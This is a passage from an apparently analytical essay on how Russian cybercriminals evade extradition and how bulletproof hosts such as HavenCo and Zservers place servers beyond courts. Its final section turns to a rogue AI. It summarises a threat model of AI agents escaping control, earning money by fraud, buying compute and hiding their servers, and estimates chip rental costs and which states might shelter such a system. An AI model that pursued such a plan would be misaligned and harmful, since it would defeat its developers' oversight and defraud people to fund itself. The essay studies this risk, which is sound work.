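Other recent cases show roughly how Armenia handles such arrests. The police can apparently hold a wanted foreigner for about three days without a court order. On 12 June 2026 they arrested the Russian mathematician Mikhail Verbitsky, whom Russia wanted on charges of justifying terrorism and discrediting the army. He left custody 72 hours later because Russia had not sent Armenian prosecutors a formal request, according to Caucasian Knot's *Mikhail Verbitsky has been released from custody in Armenia*. Meduza's *Russian math professor freed in Armenia* (2026) reports that he still could not leave the country, even though he had a ticket to Israel.

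If the extradition request does arrive, a court can order a longer detention. Three days after Giorgi Kinoyan's arrest, a Yerevan court ordered him detained for 40 days (Mchedlidze, 2025, *Georgian Fighter in Ukraine Detained in Armenia on Russian Extradition Request*).

Armenian judges do not always agree to detain suspects wanted by the United States. In August 2016, prosecutors asked to detain Sergei Mironov for 40 days. The United States accused Mironov, a Russian programmer, of illegally transferring American military technology. The court refused, and he left the building with a Russian diplomat, according to Caucasian Knot's *Yerevan court refuses to arrest Mironov* (2016). OCCRP's *Armenia Court Frees Russian Wanted by US* adds that he could live freely in Yerevan while officials considered the extradition request.

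Ermakov was still in custody on 20 July, after three weeks. The Justice Ministry confirmed that he was in Vardashen prison and that it was considering his extradition. According to the Russian site Lenta.ru, his brother told RIA Novosti that the family's lawyer had flown to Armenia but had not been allowed to see him, and that the family had phoned five or six other lawyers. The defence was also trying to send evidence to the Armenians through Russia's Foreign Ministry.

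The last news of him is from 21 July, when his brother said in RIA Novosti's *Россиянину Ермакову могут продлить арест в Армении на 60 дней* (2026) that the authorities might extend the detention by 60 days. Armenia does not appear to have announced a decision since. On 10 September, The Moscow Times listed the Russians extradited to the United States for cybercrime that summer, and none had come from Armenia.

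Courts in countries with closer ties to the United States also release suspects. Intel 471's *How an alleged Russian hacker slipped away* (2025) describes the case of Andrei Tarasov, a Russian living in Berlin. German police arrested him in July 2023 on US computer crime charges, but he was released from Moabit Prison in January 2024.

### How a light sentence at home can obstruct extradition

The other Ermakov is in Russia, where a court sentenced him in November 2024 over the SugarLocker ransomware. The Record called the sentence probation, but Channel Five, which says it has the case file, describes it as two years of restricted freedom, including a ban on leaving the country.

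Its report also cites an unnamed source who said that Ermakov had worked under the protection of Marat Tambiev, the former investigator from whom Russia seized $10 million in Bitcoin in the Infraud case. The source said Ermakov began to cooperate and give evidence after the authorities arrested Tambiev. If so, Ermakov may have been arrested because he had lost his protector, and he may have earned a light sentence by testifying.

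A sentence like this can make extradition harder, most simply through its travel ban, because foreign police cannot arrest a man who never leaves Russia. If the two years ran from the verdict, the ban ended around the end of November 2026.

The second obstacle is the rule against punishing a person twice for the same conduct, known as double jeopardy or *ne bis in idem*. Extradition treaties commonly forbid a state to surrender someone its own courts have already tried for the same offence. Some states also respect foreign judgments, so a hacker on holiday there could argue that Russia has already punished him. The judges would not normally ask whether the punishment was severe enough, so two years of restricted freedom could protect him as well as ten years in prison.

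The extent of this protection depends on which crimes the first court tried him for. Ermakov's Russian case covered the creation and sale of SugarLocker between March 2021 and April 2022. The REvil attacks were separate crimes, though some took place in the same months, and the Medibank theft came later, in October 2022. His conviction should therefore do little to prevent extradition for either. The same applies to the REvil members Russia convicted of card fraud. A Russian prosecutor who wanted to protect a hacker abroad would have to charge him with the attacks themselves, which Russia has mostly avoided doing.

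### Rival extradition requests

Russia can also try to recover a suspect by charging him with a crime at home and sending its own extradition request to the country holding him. That country then has to choose between the two requests. The European Convention on Extradition, which Russia and most European states have joined, requires governments to consider how serious the offences are, where they took place, which request came first, the suspect's nationality, and whether the state that receives him first could later extradite him to the other.

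The last of these should count heavily against Russia, because Russia cannot extradite a Russian suspect to the United States, while the United States can return him to Russia after his trial or sentence. A government that sends him to Russia first has in practice refused the American request permanently. The suspect usually has good reason to support the Russian request, especially if he expects a lighter sentence at home.

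The best-known contest of this kind was over Alexander Vinnik, whom Greek police arrested in July 2017 while he was on holiday with his family. US prosecutors accused him of running BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange that they said had received more than $4 billion in bitcoin and laundered money for criminals, including ransomware groups. Russia requested his extradition on a far smaller fraud charge, and Vinnik agreed to go there. France then made a third request. The case spent more than two years in the Greek courts before the justice minister decided to send him first to France, then to the United States and finally to Russia.

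He arrived in France in January 2020. A Paris court acquitted him of involvement in the Locky ransomware attacks but sentenced him to five years in prison for money laundering. He reached California in August 2022, five years after his arrest. Russia's request failed, but it probably contributed to the delay.

Russia had more success in Kazakhstan. In June 2023, Kazakhstan arrested the cybersecurity executive Nikita Kislitsin at the request of the United States, which accused him of buying illegally obtained personal data. Russia filed its own request, accusing him of extortion and illegal access to data, and reportedly urged Kazakhstan not to rush. In December, Russian prosecutors announced that Kazakhstan would send him to Russia, according to RFE/RL. The Russian charges may have been genuine, but Russia would have had reason to file them even if they were not, to keep him from being sent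 to the United States.

Greece is a member of NATO and the European Union, while Kazakhstan has a long border with Russia and close economic ties to it. Two cases can't prove that these relationships decided the outcome, but they suggest that Kazakhstan is a safer destination than Greece for a Russian suspect.

### Prisoner exchanges

If Russia cannot stop an extradition, it can still bargain for the prisoner's return. On 1 August 2024, Russia and several Western countries exchanged 24 people. Eight were Russians going home, including several convicted cybercriminals. Russia reportedly released the other 16, including the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Evan Gershkovich and the former US Marine Paul Whelan (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024).

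One of the cybercriminals was Roman Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament. He had run some of the busiest markets for stolen payment card data. American agents had detained him in the Maldives in 2014 without an extradition hearing, and Russia called it a kidnapping. Another was Vladislav Klyushin, who owned a Moscow technology company with government clients. Swiss police arrested him when he arrived for a skiing holiday in March 2021. A Boston jury later found that he had traded shares using company results that hackers had stolen before publication.

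Moscow may have wanted another prisoner more than either man. The group also included Vadim Krasikov, whom a German court had convicted of a murder in Berlin, and Putin had publicly hinted that he wanted Krasikov back. Because the exchange involved 24 people, outsiders cannot tell how much either hacker mattered to the deal.

A simpler exchange followed in February 2025. Russia freed Marc Fogel, an American teacher serving 14 years for bringing medical cannabis into the country, and the United States released Vinnik. Vinnik had pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy in May 2024 and was awaiting sentencing, facing up to 20 years in prison.

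Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, did not reach an American court. French police arrested him at a Paris airport in June 2025 at the request of the United States, where prosecutors suspected him of negotiating ransoms for a group that had attacked about 900 organisations. His lawyer said that he was hopeless with computers and had bought a second-hand one that somebody else must have used. In January 2026 France reportedly exchanged him for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher whom Russia had imprisoned for failing to register as a "foreign agent".

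| Prisoner | Arrest | Sentence | Time in custody | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Seleznev | Maldives, July 2014 | 27 years | About 10 years | August 2024, group exchange |
| Vladislav Klyushin | Switzerland, March 2021 | 9 years | 3 years 4 months | August 2024, group exchange |
| Alexander Vinnik | Greece, July 2017 | 5 years in France, none in the United States | 7 years 6 months | February 2025, for Marc Fogel |
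| Daniil Kasatkin | France, June 2025 | No trial | Between 6 and 7 months | January 2026, reportedly for Laurent Vinatier |

Seleznev and Klyushin each served about 37% of their sentences. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for every year of a sentence, so with full credit Seleznev would have left prison in about 2037 and Klyushin in late 2028. The exchange therefore shortened Seleznev's time in prison by roughly 13 years and Klyushin's by roughly four.

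Kasatkin's case differs from the others because France released a suspect in an American investigation to recover a French citizen. Washington may have agreed, but no American prisoner is known to have been freed in return. A state that arrests someone at American request may be able to exchange that prisoner for its own citizens held in Russia.

### Do exchanges reward hostage-taking?

Critics of these deals argue that they encourage Russia to arrest more foreigners. Russian police can easily find an American or a Frenchman to charge with something, whereas the FBI may need years to identify a hacker and wait for him to travel. If each side then gives up one prisoner, Russia has done much less work to get the one it trades. Each arrest of a valuable Russian abroad also gives Moscow another reason to imprison foreigners.

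Russia arrested Vinatier in June 2024, a year before the French police detained Kasatkin, so it can't have taken him in order to get Kasatkin back. But a government that expects to need prisoners later can arrest them in advance, without a particular exchange in mind. Russia also jails foreigners for reasons unrelated to exchanges, just as it jails many of its own citizens. Nobody can observe how many foreigners it would hold if Western governments refused to trade, so any estimate of the incentive is a guess.

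Supporters of the exchanges argue that Gershkovich was a reporter doing his job, and that a 14-year sentence for a small amount of cannabis was grossly disproportionate. Leaving these prisoners in Russia would have done them certain and severe harm, in the hope of protecting unknown travellers later. That hope is reasonable only if Russia believes that governments will keep refusing to trade, and Western governments, under pressure from prisoners' families, have seldom refused for long.

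The second part of their reply is that the hackers were still punished. This is convincing for Seleznev, who spent a decade in custody, and for Vinnik, who spent more than seven years. Klyushin was held for three years and four months, about as long as the luckier REvil defendants spent in custody in Russia. The argument hardly works for Kasatkin, who was held for about half a year. If he was innocent, he lost that time for nothing and never had the chance to clear his name.

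Exchanges could also make arrests a weaker deterrent if hackers came to expect a rescue. So far an ordinary ransomware affiliate has little reason to expect one. None of the four men in the table had been convicted of a ransomware attack, and at least two were well connected in Moscow. No exchange is known to have freed any of the six ransomware suspects whom other countries surrendered to the United States in recent years, including the Russians Volkov and Panev. Vasinskyi is Ukrainian, so he can hardly count on Moscow to ask for him.

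The danger to Western travellers is therefore a stronger objection to the exchanges than any reassurance they give hackers. Governments could make hostage-taking less rewarding by refusing to trade a hacker until he has served several years, but the people in Russian prisons would have to wait too. Fogel had already been in custody for three and a half years when Russia released him.

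## Servers placed beyond foreign courts: HavenCo and Zservers

A hacker who stays safely in Russia still needs servers to launch attacks and store stolen files. A court can order police to seize a server on its own territory, but it has to ask the host state for help with a server abroad, much as prosecutors do when a suspect is abroad. Some hosting companies have tried to profit from this limit. HavenCo, which opened in 2000 on an old sea fort off England, advertised itself as a refuge for data that other countries' courts might want. Zservers, a Russian company, rented servers to criminals, including affiliates of the LockBit ransomware group.

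### A fort that claimed to be a state

Sealand is a platform on two concrete legs, seven miles off the English coast. Britain built it during the Second World War for anti-aircraft guns. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality, with its own constitution, stamps and passports. Neither Britain nor the United States recognises it as a state.

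Supporters of Sealand's independence often cite a 1968 British court case in which Bates and his son Michael escaped firearms charges because the platform lay outside territorial waters, then three miles wide. According to Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), a law professor's history of the venture, the judge held only that Parliament had not applied the firearms law that far from shore. He did not rule that Parliament lacked the power to do so. In 1987 Britain extended its waters to twelve miles, which put the platform inside them, so Sealand's legal claim was already weak when HavenCo arrived. Grimmelmann thinks the Bates family's main protection was the British defence ministry's reluctance to use force against them.

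HavenCo's founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met in 1998 at a cryptography conference on Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean. Both wanted to create a data haven, a place with good computers and few rules about what people may store on them. Anguilla was unsuitable because gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court could shut down a company. Sealand had no such laws, and its ruling family liked the idea.

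HavenCo expected its typical customer to be a business that wanted to keep records away from courts. If a company stored its email only on Sealand, it could tell an investigator that it had no copies in the office. HavenCo would also host casinos and accept anonymous payments, but it would not allow spam, child pornography or drug money. The founders hoped eventually to keep customers' data encrypted even while the servers processed it, so that HavenCo could not read it.

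HavenCo's founders also planned for an attack. Four armed guards would always be on duty, and nitrogen would fill the machine rooms so that nobody could enter without breathing equipment. If attackers got in, the staff would switch off the server, perhaps destroy it, and refund the customer. Britain could cut a cable, so the founders planned links to several countries and a backup satellite connection. They told investors that if all this failed, they would accept British law and run an ordinary data centre.

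### Why HavenCo failed

The founders predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. In 2003 Lackey, who had left the company, told a hacker conference that it was practically defunct. It had attracted about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The nitrogen was a myth, and visitors could not enter the machine rooms because there was almost nothing in them.

HavenCo had few customers, partly because owners who moved their data to Sealand were still subject to courts in the countries where they lived or did business. A British court might hesitate to seize a server on Sealand, but it could order a company with an office in London to produce the files, and punish the directors if they refused. One customer, which sold unauthorised accelerators for IBM minicomputers, later had to settle a lawsuit with IBM.

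Gambling sites usually had to set up a company in a country to take payments there, and they then tended to rent servers there too. Lackey concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc." He estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land, partly because equipment had to arrive by inflatable boat. Many customers could get hosting under tolerant laws elsewhere for much less. The Tibetan government in exile, a HavenCo client, later used a hosting company in Arkansas.

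The network was also poor, even without government interference. The fibre-optic link to England was late, and the company providing service over it went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which cut HavenCo off for two months. The satellite link carried only 128 kilobits per second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. When attackers flooded the network with traffic, outages sometimes lasted for days.

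HavenCo eventually lost its servers to its host, Sealand. It had promised Sealand large cash payments, expecting quick profits, and fell behind on them. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed to stream films from Sealand using DVDs he had bought legally. The Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would get Britain to pressure them. That November they offered to take over the company and start paying its debts.

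Lackey says the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept personal computers he had left behind. He also says the company owed him $220,000. Michael Bates disputes this and says that he too put a lot of time and money into HavenCo and received almost nothing. Lackey had no independent court on Sealand to appeal to. The founders had considered the danger in their business plan but dismissed it, reasoning that once they had occupied the platform, "we will control Sealand".

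Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because of too little law rather than too much. It rejected other countries' laws but relied on international law to protect Sealand from Britain, and on Sealand's own law to protect the company from the Bates family. No court or official would enforce either on HavenCo's behalf. In *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that the company's model "took law itself a bit too much for granted". The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu instead attribute the failure to governments' ability to control a haven through the banks and other companies it needs.

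Grimmelmann's argument explains very well how the founders lost HavenCo, but less well why it was already failing. It was barely covering its running costs and would probably have closed even if Sealand's ruler had kept every promise. Goldsmith and Wu are closer to the truth about the customers, although no government seems to have ordered a bank to cut HavenCo off. Its customers needed banks in ordinary countries, which was enough to make Sealand unattractive.

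Under the Bates family, HavenCo banned copyright infringement and other material that its founders might have welcomed. Its website went offline in 2008, and the address then pointed to a server elsewhere.

### Zservers, in Barnaul and Amsterdam

Zservers had less trouble finding customers. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, the US Treasury's database of sanctioned people and companies, lists addresses for it in the Netherlands and in Barnaul, the Siberian city where Polyanin is thought to live. The database gives its founding date as February 2011. According to Bits of Blocks' *Australia sanctions Zservers in coordinated ransomware sanctions*, the company had data centres in Russia, Bulgaria, the Netherlands, the United States and Finland.

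Police call a company like Zservers a bulletproof host because it knowingly rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints about them. Dutch police say Zservers advertised that customers could commit crimes from its servers and pay anonymously in cryptocurrency, and that it would not identify them to investigators. In 2023 it leased equipment and a Russian internet address to a LockBit affiliate, according to Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers*.

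On 11 February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers. The United States also sanctioned two of its administrators, Alexander Mishin and Aleksandr Bolshakov. Britain sanctioned both men, four other employees and a British front company, XHOST Internet Solutions, according to the UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*. Australia was responding to the Medibank data theft, and this was the first time it had used its cyber sanctions against a business. Australian Defence Ministers' *Further cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyberattack* (2025) gives a maximum penalty of ten years in prison for providing assets to Zservers or dealing with its assets.

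The American sanctions freeze any property Zservers has in the United States and forbid Americans to supply it with money, goods or services. Foreign banks that deal with it risk sanctions themselves, according to the *US Treasury Report* (2025). But sanctions are orders to third parties and do not authorise anyone to enter a building in Amsterdam and unplug a server.

The next day, Dutch police seized 127 servers from a data centre on Paul van Vlissingenstraat after an investigation of more than a year, and linked them to Conti as well as LockBit. CyberInsider's *Police dismantle bulletproof hosting provider ZServers/XHost* describes it as the first time the Dutch authorities had physically shut down a host of this kind. The police needed no help from Russia because the servers were on Dutch territory. Warminsky's *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers* reports that they announced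 no arrests. They planned to examine the data on the servers, which may identify customers who live in countries that would arrest them.

Australia had already attacked the company's systems remotely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024-25* (2025) says that the agency's hackers disrupted servers holding stolen data, and that this made the sanctions possible. The agency's head, Abigail Bradshaw, said the servers were in Europe in an interview for Sian Powell's *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks*. She did not name a country, so it is unclear whether they included the machines in Amsterdam. An operation like this can disrupt a server without the host state's consent, but the owner can restore the data if he has a copy elsewhere.

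### Why a Russian company kept servers in the Netherlands

Zservers does not appear to have explained publicly why it used Amsterdam, but it probably did so because the city has some of the best internet connections in the world and is close to many potential victims. A Dutch internet address probably also helped, because it attracts less suspicion than a Russian one. A Western company can block all traffic from Russia without losing much business, but blocking the Netherlands would cut it off from many ordinary websites.

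The Dutch authorities were also slow to act against such hosts. Security Affairs blames weak laws and suggests requiring hosting companies to check who their customers are. A paper published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025) distinguishes hosts that deliberately help criminals from careless ones that do little to keep them out. Police and prosecutors had warned three ministries about both kinds in 2022. Conti broke up that year, so criminals had probably been using Zservers' machines in Amsterdam for well over two years before the raid.

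The company rented space in a data centre used by other businesses. Public Spectrum's *Cybersecurity fills bulletproof hosting's holes* reports a warning from the Australian authorities that bulletproof hosts often rent from legitimate providers who are unaware of the crimes. Police then have to find out which machines belong to the host and gather enough evidence to seize them without harming the other tenants.

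Zservers may have accepted the risk of a raid. Servers are fairly cheap, and customers who keep copies of their data elsewhere can move to another machine. The company could not easily replace its staff, but they were in Russia, where they were unlikely to face arrest. Dutch police also could not reach any servers there, or any bitcoin for which the company kept the keys itself.

HavenCo had put its servers offshore, but its customers were still within reach of ordinary courts. Zservers kept its people out of reach even though some of its servers were exposed, which was the better arrangement for a criminal business. It lost equipment and perhaps some customers in a raid, but apparently nobody was arrested.

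### Aeza and Media Land

Aeza, another Russian host, kept operating for at least part of the four months after the United States sanctioned it in July 2025. Its managers changed the branding and moved its infrastructure to Hypercore, a company they had registered in Britain, according to The Dallas Express. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November. No public account seems to show whether Aeza still operates.

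Media Land, which the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned at the same time, had served criminals for about ten years, according to the Australian Federal Police (2025). AP's *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reports that the sanctions also covered three of its managers and three affiliated businesses. One of the businesses, Data Center Kirishi, is named after a town near St Petersburg. If Media Land has its own building there, as the name suggests, it may depend less on foreign landlords than Zservers did. It is unclear whether Media Land stayed online after the sanctions.

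The Dutch police have continued to seize servers, taking more than 250 from another host in November 2025. The seizure shut down thousands of virtual servers, the separate systems that customers rent on a shared machine. According to a government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette, the host was used only for crime.

Seizing servers can work against a network that has evaded sanctions. News that the European Union was about to sanction the host PQHosting leaked nearly two weeks early, and before the sanctions arrived PQHosting's network, Stark, moved to a Dutch company, WorkTitans, which reached the wider internet through a single provider. About a year later, in May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested the two men who controlled WorkTitans and seized more than 800 servers, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Unlike the staff of Zservers, these men were in a country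 where the investigators could arrest them.

### What a server needs from its surroundings

Even a server that is safe from seizure can stop working, because it depends on people elsewhere, some of whom live in other countries and must obey the courts there.

| What the server needs | Who provides it | Which outsiders can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The local grid, or generators on site | Fuel suppliers, if the host imports fuel |
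| Network links | Cable and satellite companies, and the networks they connect to | Foreign carriers, neighbouring states, and states that block its addresses |
| Spare parts | Manufacturers and dealers, often abroad | Exporting states, unless smugglers get around them |
| Payment | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | States that can impose sanctions or give orders to these companies |
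| A tolerant host | The government and the owner of the building | Nobody directly, though other states can press or bargain with the host |

Power is the hardest of these for foreigners to cut, short of sabotage. Russia produces its own fuel and electricity, and a few racks of servers use too little for anyone to notice. Sealand had to bring in supplies by sea. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a British helicopter and a firefighting tug came to help, so Sealand's physical survival depended partly on Britain, whose law it rejected.

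A server is easier to cut off if it has only a few network links. HavenCo went offline when one supplier went bankrupt, and Grimmelmann notes that Sealand's few connections would also have made it easy for other countries to block. Russia has many links abroad, and a hosting company there can hide behind IP addresses rented from companies in other countries. Cutting the links leaves a server running, but a hosting company can't sell access to machines its customers can't reach.

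A ban on spare parts works slowly because disks and power supplies fail over a period of years. Ordinary servers also use common parts, which a host can buy from many dealers and keep as spares. The specialised chips that large AI models need are much harder to replace.

HavenCo's casino customers had a serious weakness because they needed to take payments from the public. Ransomware groups already receive ransoms in cryptocurrency and can pay a host the same way. The American sanctions list includes three bitcoin addresses belonging to Zservers, so an exchange that obeys American law should refuse to handle money from those addresses. The listing cannot stop one person from sending bitcoin directly to another, but it can make the money harder to spend.

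A company can arrange backups for power, network links, parts and payment, but it cannot easily arrange a backup for whoever controls the place where its servers are. The Bates family took control of HavenCo's servers within days of an agreement, without a foreign court. Russian officials could do the same to servers in Barnaul, but foreign governments can only try to give them a reason to.

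## Could a rogue AI find compute in a state that refuses to help?

A rogue AI would need specialised chips. These cost far more than the ordinary servers that Zservers rented out, and American export controls restrict their sale to Russia and China. Nobody has publicly reported an AI escaping its developer and running on computers in an uncooperative state, so this case is hypothetical, and the evidence is mostly chip prices, trade records and how governments have treated human criminals.

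### METR's threat model

METR is a Californian research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR examined whether agents outside human control could earn money, buy compute and run more and more copies of themselves, and found no decisive barrier.

METR gave email fraud against businesses as an example of how rogue agents could earn money. It estimated that agents with 5% of the existing market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which they could spend on chips. An AI is not a legal person and cannot sign a contract in its own name, but METR judged that the identity checks of the time would not stop a capable buyer. The agents would then have to survive attempts to shut them down. After consulting specialists, METR concluded that agents spread over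 many sites could probably keep most of those sites hidden from the authorities.

The authors disagreed about whether such a population could reach the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An AI can run on a few chips, but thousands would let it do the work of a large organisation. METR was not prioritising rogue replication at the time, although it thought some of the abilities involved were worth testing.

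The income estimate is probably the weakest part of the argument. The 5% share is an illustration rather than a forecast, and human fraudsters and the banks that try to stop them now use AI too. Launderers also take a cut of stolen money and victims recover some of it, so less is left to spend.

Other parts of the argument have become easier to accept since 2024. Agents are much more capable, and some good models are available to anyone. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* points out that nobody can switch off an open-weight model, whereas an American company can cut off a cloud customer. An open-weight model doesn't have to escape from its developer, because anyone can download it, run it and lose control of it.

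The world also has many more chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, estimates that global AI compute is 17.1 million H100-equivalents and has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Ten thousand H100-equivalents is now about one in every 1,700, and at that growth rate would have been about one in 500 a year earlier.

### What 10,000 chips would cost

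Running 10,000 chips continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 87.6 million chip-hours, which costs about $175 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Prices have changed considerably since METR wrote. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, as AI companies competed for chips. Short-term rentals cost more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), which the rental marketplace Akash updated in November, puts most prices between $2 and $7 an hour, with a median of about $3.39. Akash sells these rentals, so its figures deserve some caution.

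| Price per chip-hour | Basis | 10,000 chips for a year | Eight chips for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 | $149 million | $119,000 |
| $2.00 | Assumption | $175 million | $140,000 |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | $206 million | $165,000 |
| $3.39 | Median short-term price, late 2026 | $297 million | $238,000 |
| $7.00 | Top of the usual short-term range | $613 million | $491,000 |

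These sums are of the same order of magnitude as METR's income estimate. Agents that earned $200 million a year and spent all of it on compute could rent about 11,400 chips at $2 an hour, but only about 6,700 at $3.39. A rogue AI would probably have to pay the higher price or more, because a customer with something to hide is unlikely to get a long contract at the lower price. It might also find nothing to rent, since SemiAnalysis reported that short-term capacity had sold out.

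Power is a smaller problem. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, 10,000 H100s draw 14 megawatts. At an assumed five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $6 million a year, a small fraction of the rent. Cheap Siberian power would therefore save a rogue AI very little money.

An AI could keep running on far less. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold one copy of the model with some memory left to run it. The server would cost about $240,000 a year at the median price and draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Larger models would need several such servers.

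A fraud that earned a million dollars a year could pay for four copies of the AI, each of which could work on many tasks at once. They would need no help from a government and would be hard to notice. Running 1,250 copies would take 10,000 chips, which would need a data centre or space in many of them.

### Where the chips are

Most of the world's AI compute is in countries likely to cooperate with American investigators, above all the United States itself. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the American research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counted large systems rather than shipments, put the US share at about 75% and China's at about 15% as of March 2025. Because the two methods measure different things,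 these figures do not show that China's share has fallen.

China's total compute is uncertain because many of its chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI estimated the smuggled compute in two ways, from allegations about chips leaving the legal supply chain and from the resale market inside China. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly two million H100-equivalents. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that counts of verified Chinese systems are lower bounds.

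The official figure is similar. According to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*, the Chinese industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops in June 2026 and wants 9,800 by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and an H100 performs about a thousandth of that in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. If the ministry counts the same way, China has about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Ten thousand H100s would be less than half a percent of that total, and a large Chinese cloud company might not notice a customer using that many.

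Comparable totals for Russia are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests a severe shortage. *Putin wanted AI supremacy*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by To Vima, reports that Russia's 2024 imports of the chips needed for AI were 84% below their prewar level. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of them, up from 22% in 2021. The Russia Program says that Russian companies can adapt existing models on small clusters but cannot train large ones from scratch. A researcher at Russia's Gaidar Institute is more optimistic. He ranks Russia level with Singapore and Japan in the number of cloud clusters with AI chips in the institute's *Kirill Chernovol* (2026), but this ranking doesn't account for their size.

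Smuggling has eased the shortage somewhat. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) describes chips that reached Russia despite sanctions, some of which later turned up in drones and missiles. Even if all $108 million had been spent on H100s at an assumed $30,000 each, it would have bought only 3,600. But trade records miss some shipments. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, though their claims don't prove that they can deliver thousands.

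Russia has enough electricity for 10,000 H100s, which would draw about 14 megawatts. TASS reports that data centres and cryptocurrency miners had about four gigawatts of connected capacity in 2025, nearly 300 times that amount, although mining accounted for most of it. But the H100s would use a quarter as much power as the 56.1 megawatts that the company Cloud.ru leases, according to www1.ru's *30 Billion for Clouds* (2026). They would therefore probably be one of the largest AI clusters in Russia, and officials would want to know who owned them.

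A rogue AI could use chips in more than one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that many systems are available remotely, so their users may be in another country. An AI could store its weights in Russia and rent chips in Malaysia, much as Zservers kept its staff in Russia and some of its machines in Amsterdam. The Russian government could protect the stored copy, but Malaysian police could still seize the chips.

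### If the host state knows and protects the AI

Russia has reason to want a leading foreign model. To Vima reports that the best Russian model ranked 25th in ratings by Russian-speaking users in late 2025, behind older versions of ChatGPT. Many of the country's AI specialists have left. According to The Russia Program, some of the best-known Russian products are Chinese models with extra training. A rogue AI built on the weights of a top American model would give Russia a system it cannot build or legally buy. The security services, which already give work to some hackers, might use it for espionage, and individual officials might take bribes to leave it alone.

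But a government that knows where the machines are can get most of these benefits without protecting the AI's independence. It can seize the servers, copy the weights and run the model itself. The Bates family took HavenCo's servers in much the same way. A ransomware hacker is very different, because the FSB cannot copy his skills and needs him to be willing to work. The developer would still have lost its model, perhaps to a hostile army, but the AI would no longer be acting on its own.

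A government might leave the AI running if seizing it would destroy something valuable, such as access to foreign networks that only the running system has. Corrupt officials might also hide the AI from their superiors, or the government might wrongly believe that it controls the AI. The last possibility is the most worrying, because the government would then supply chips and protection to a system that was still pursuing its own goals.

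The host would also have to weigh the reaction of its customers and suppliers. Russia hopes to earn billions of dollars a year by selling computing services to foreigners, according to www1.ru's *Russia can earn billions from data center services exports* (2026), and harbouring a rogue AI would be unlikely to attract them. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that global companies already avoid Russian hosts because they do not want state agencies to see their clients' data, so Russia has few Western customers to lose. bne IntelliNews' *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* identifies China as the biggest customer for the Siberian data centres. China is also the main source of Russia's chips, so its objections would matter far more to Russia than those of the United States.

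### What Russia and China say about losing control

Russia tolerates ransomware groups partly because they leave Russian companies alone. A rogue AI might not leave them alone. Both governments have acknowledged that AI could escape human control.

China has been more specific. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published by a Chinese national standards committee in September 2024, lists a future risk close to METR's scenario, in which AI could acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The Chinese government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration that year, in which governments recognised problems of control as a serious risk. Russia did not sign it.

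President Putin has spoken about the danger in more general terms. In February 2024 he told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson that nobody could stop research on AI, but that countries would reach an international agreement once they recognised a threat from its uncontrolled development. At a conference in November 2025, according to To Vima, he said Russia could not allow "critical dependence on foreign systems". A rogue American AI would be a foreign system, and Russia would understand it even less well than the Chinese models it already uses.

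Such statements don't commit either government to act, and neither has said what it would do if another country reported a rogue AI on its territory. But the statements do suggest that officials in both countries would see a powerful, independent AI as a danger to themselves, which makes them less likely to deliberately protect one than to protect hackers. The bargain with hackers works because they know the police can arrest them if they attack a Russian bank. Russia could threaten to switch off the AI's servers in Russia, but this would deter the AI less because copies in other countries would keep running. The government would also have no reliable way to check in advance whether the AI would spare Russian targets.

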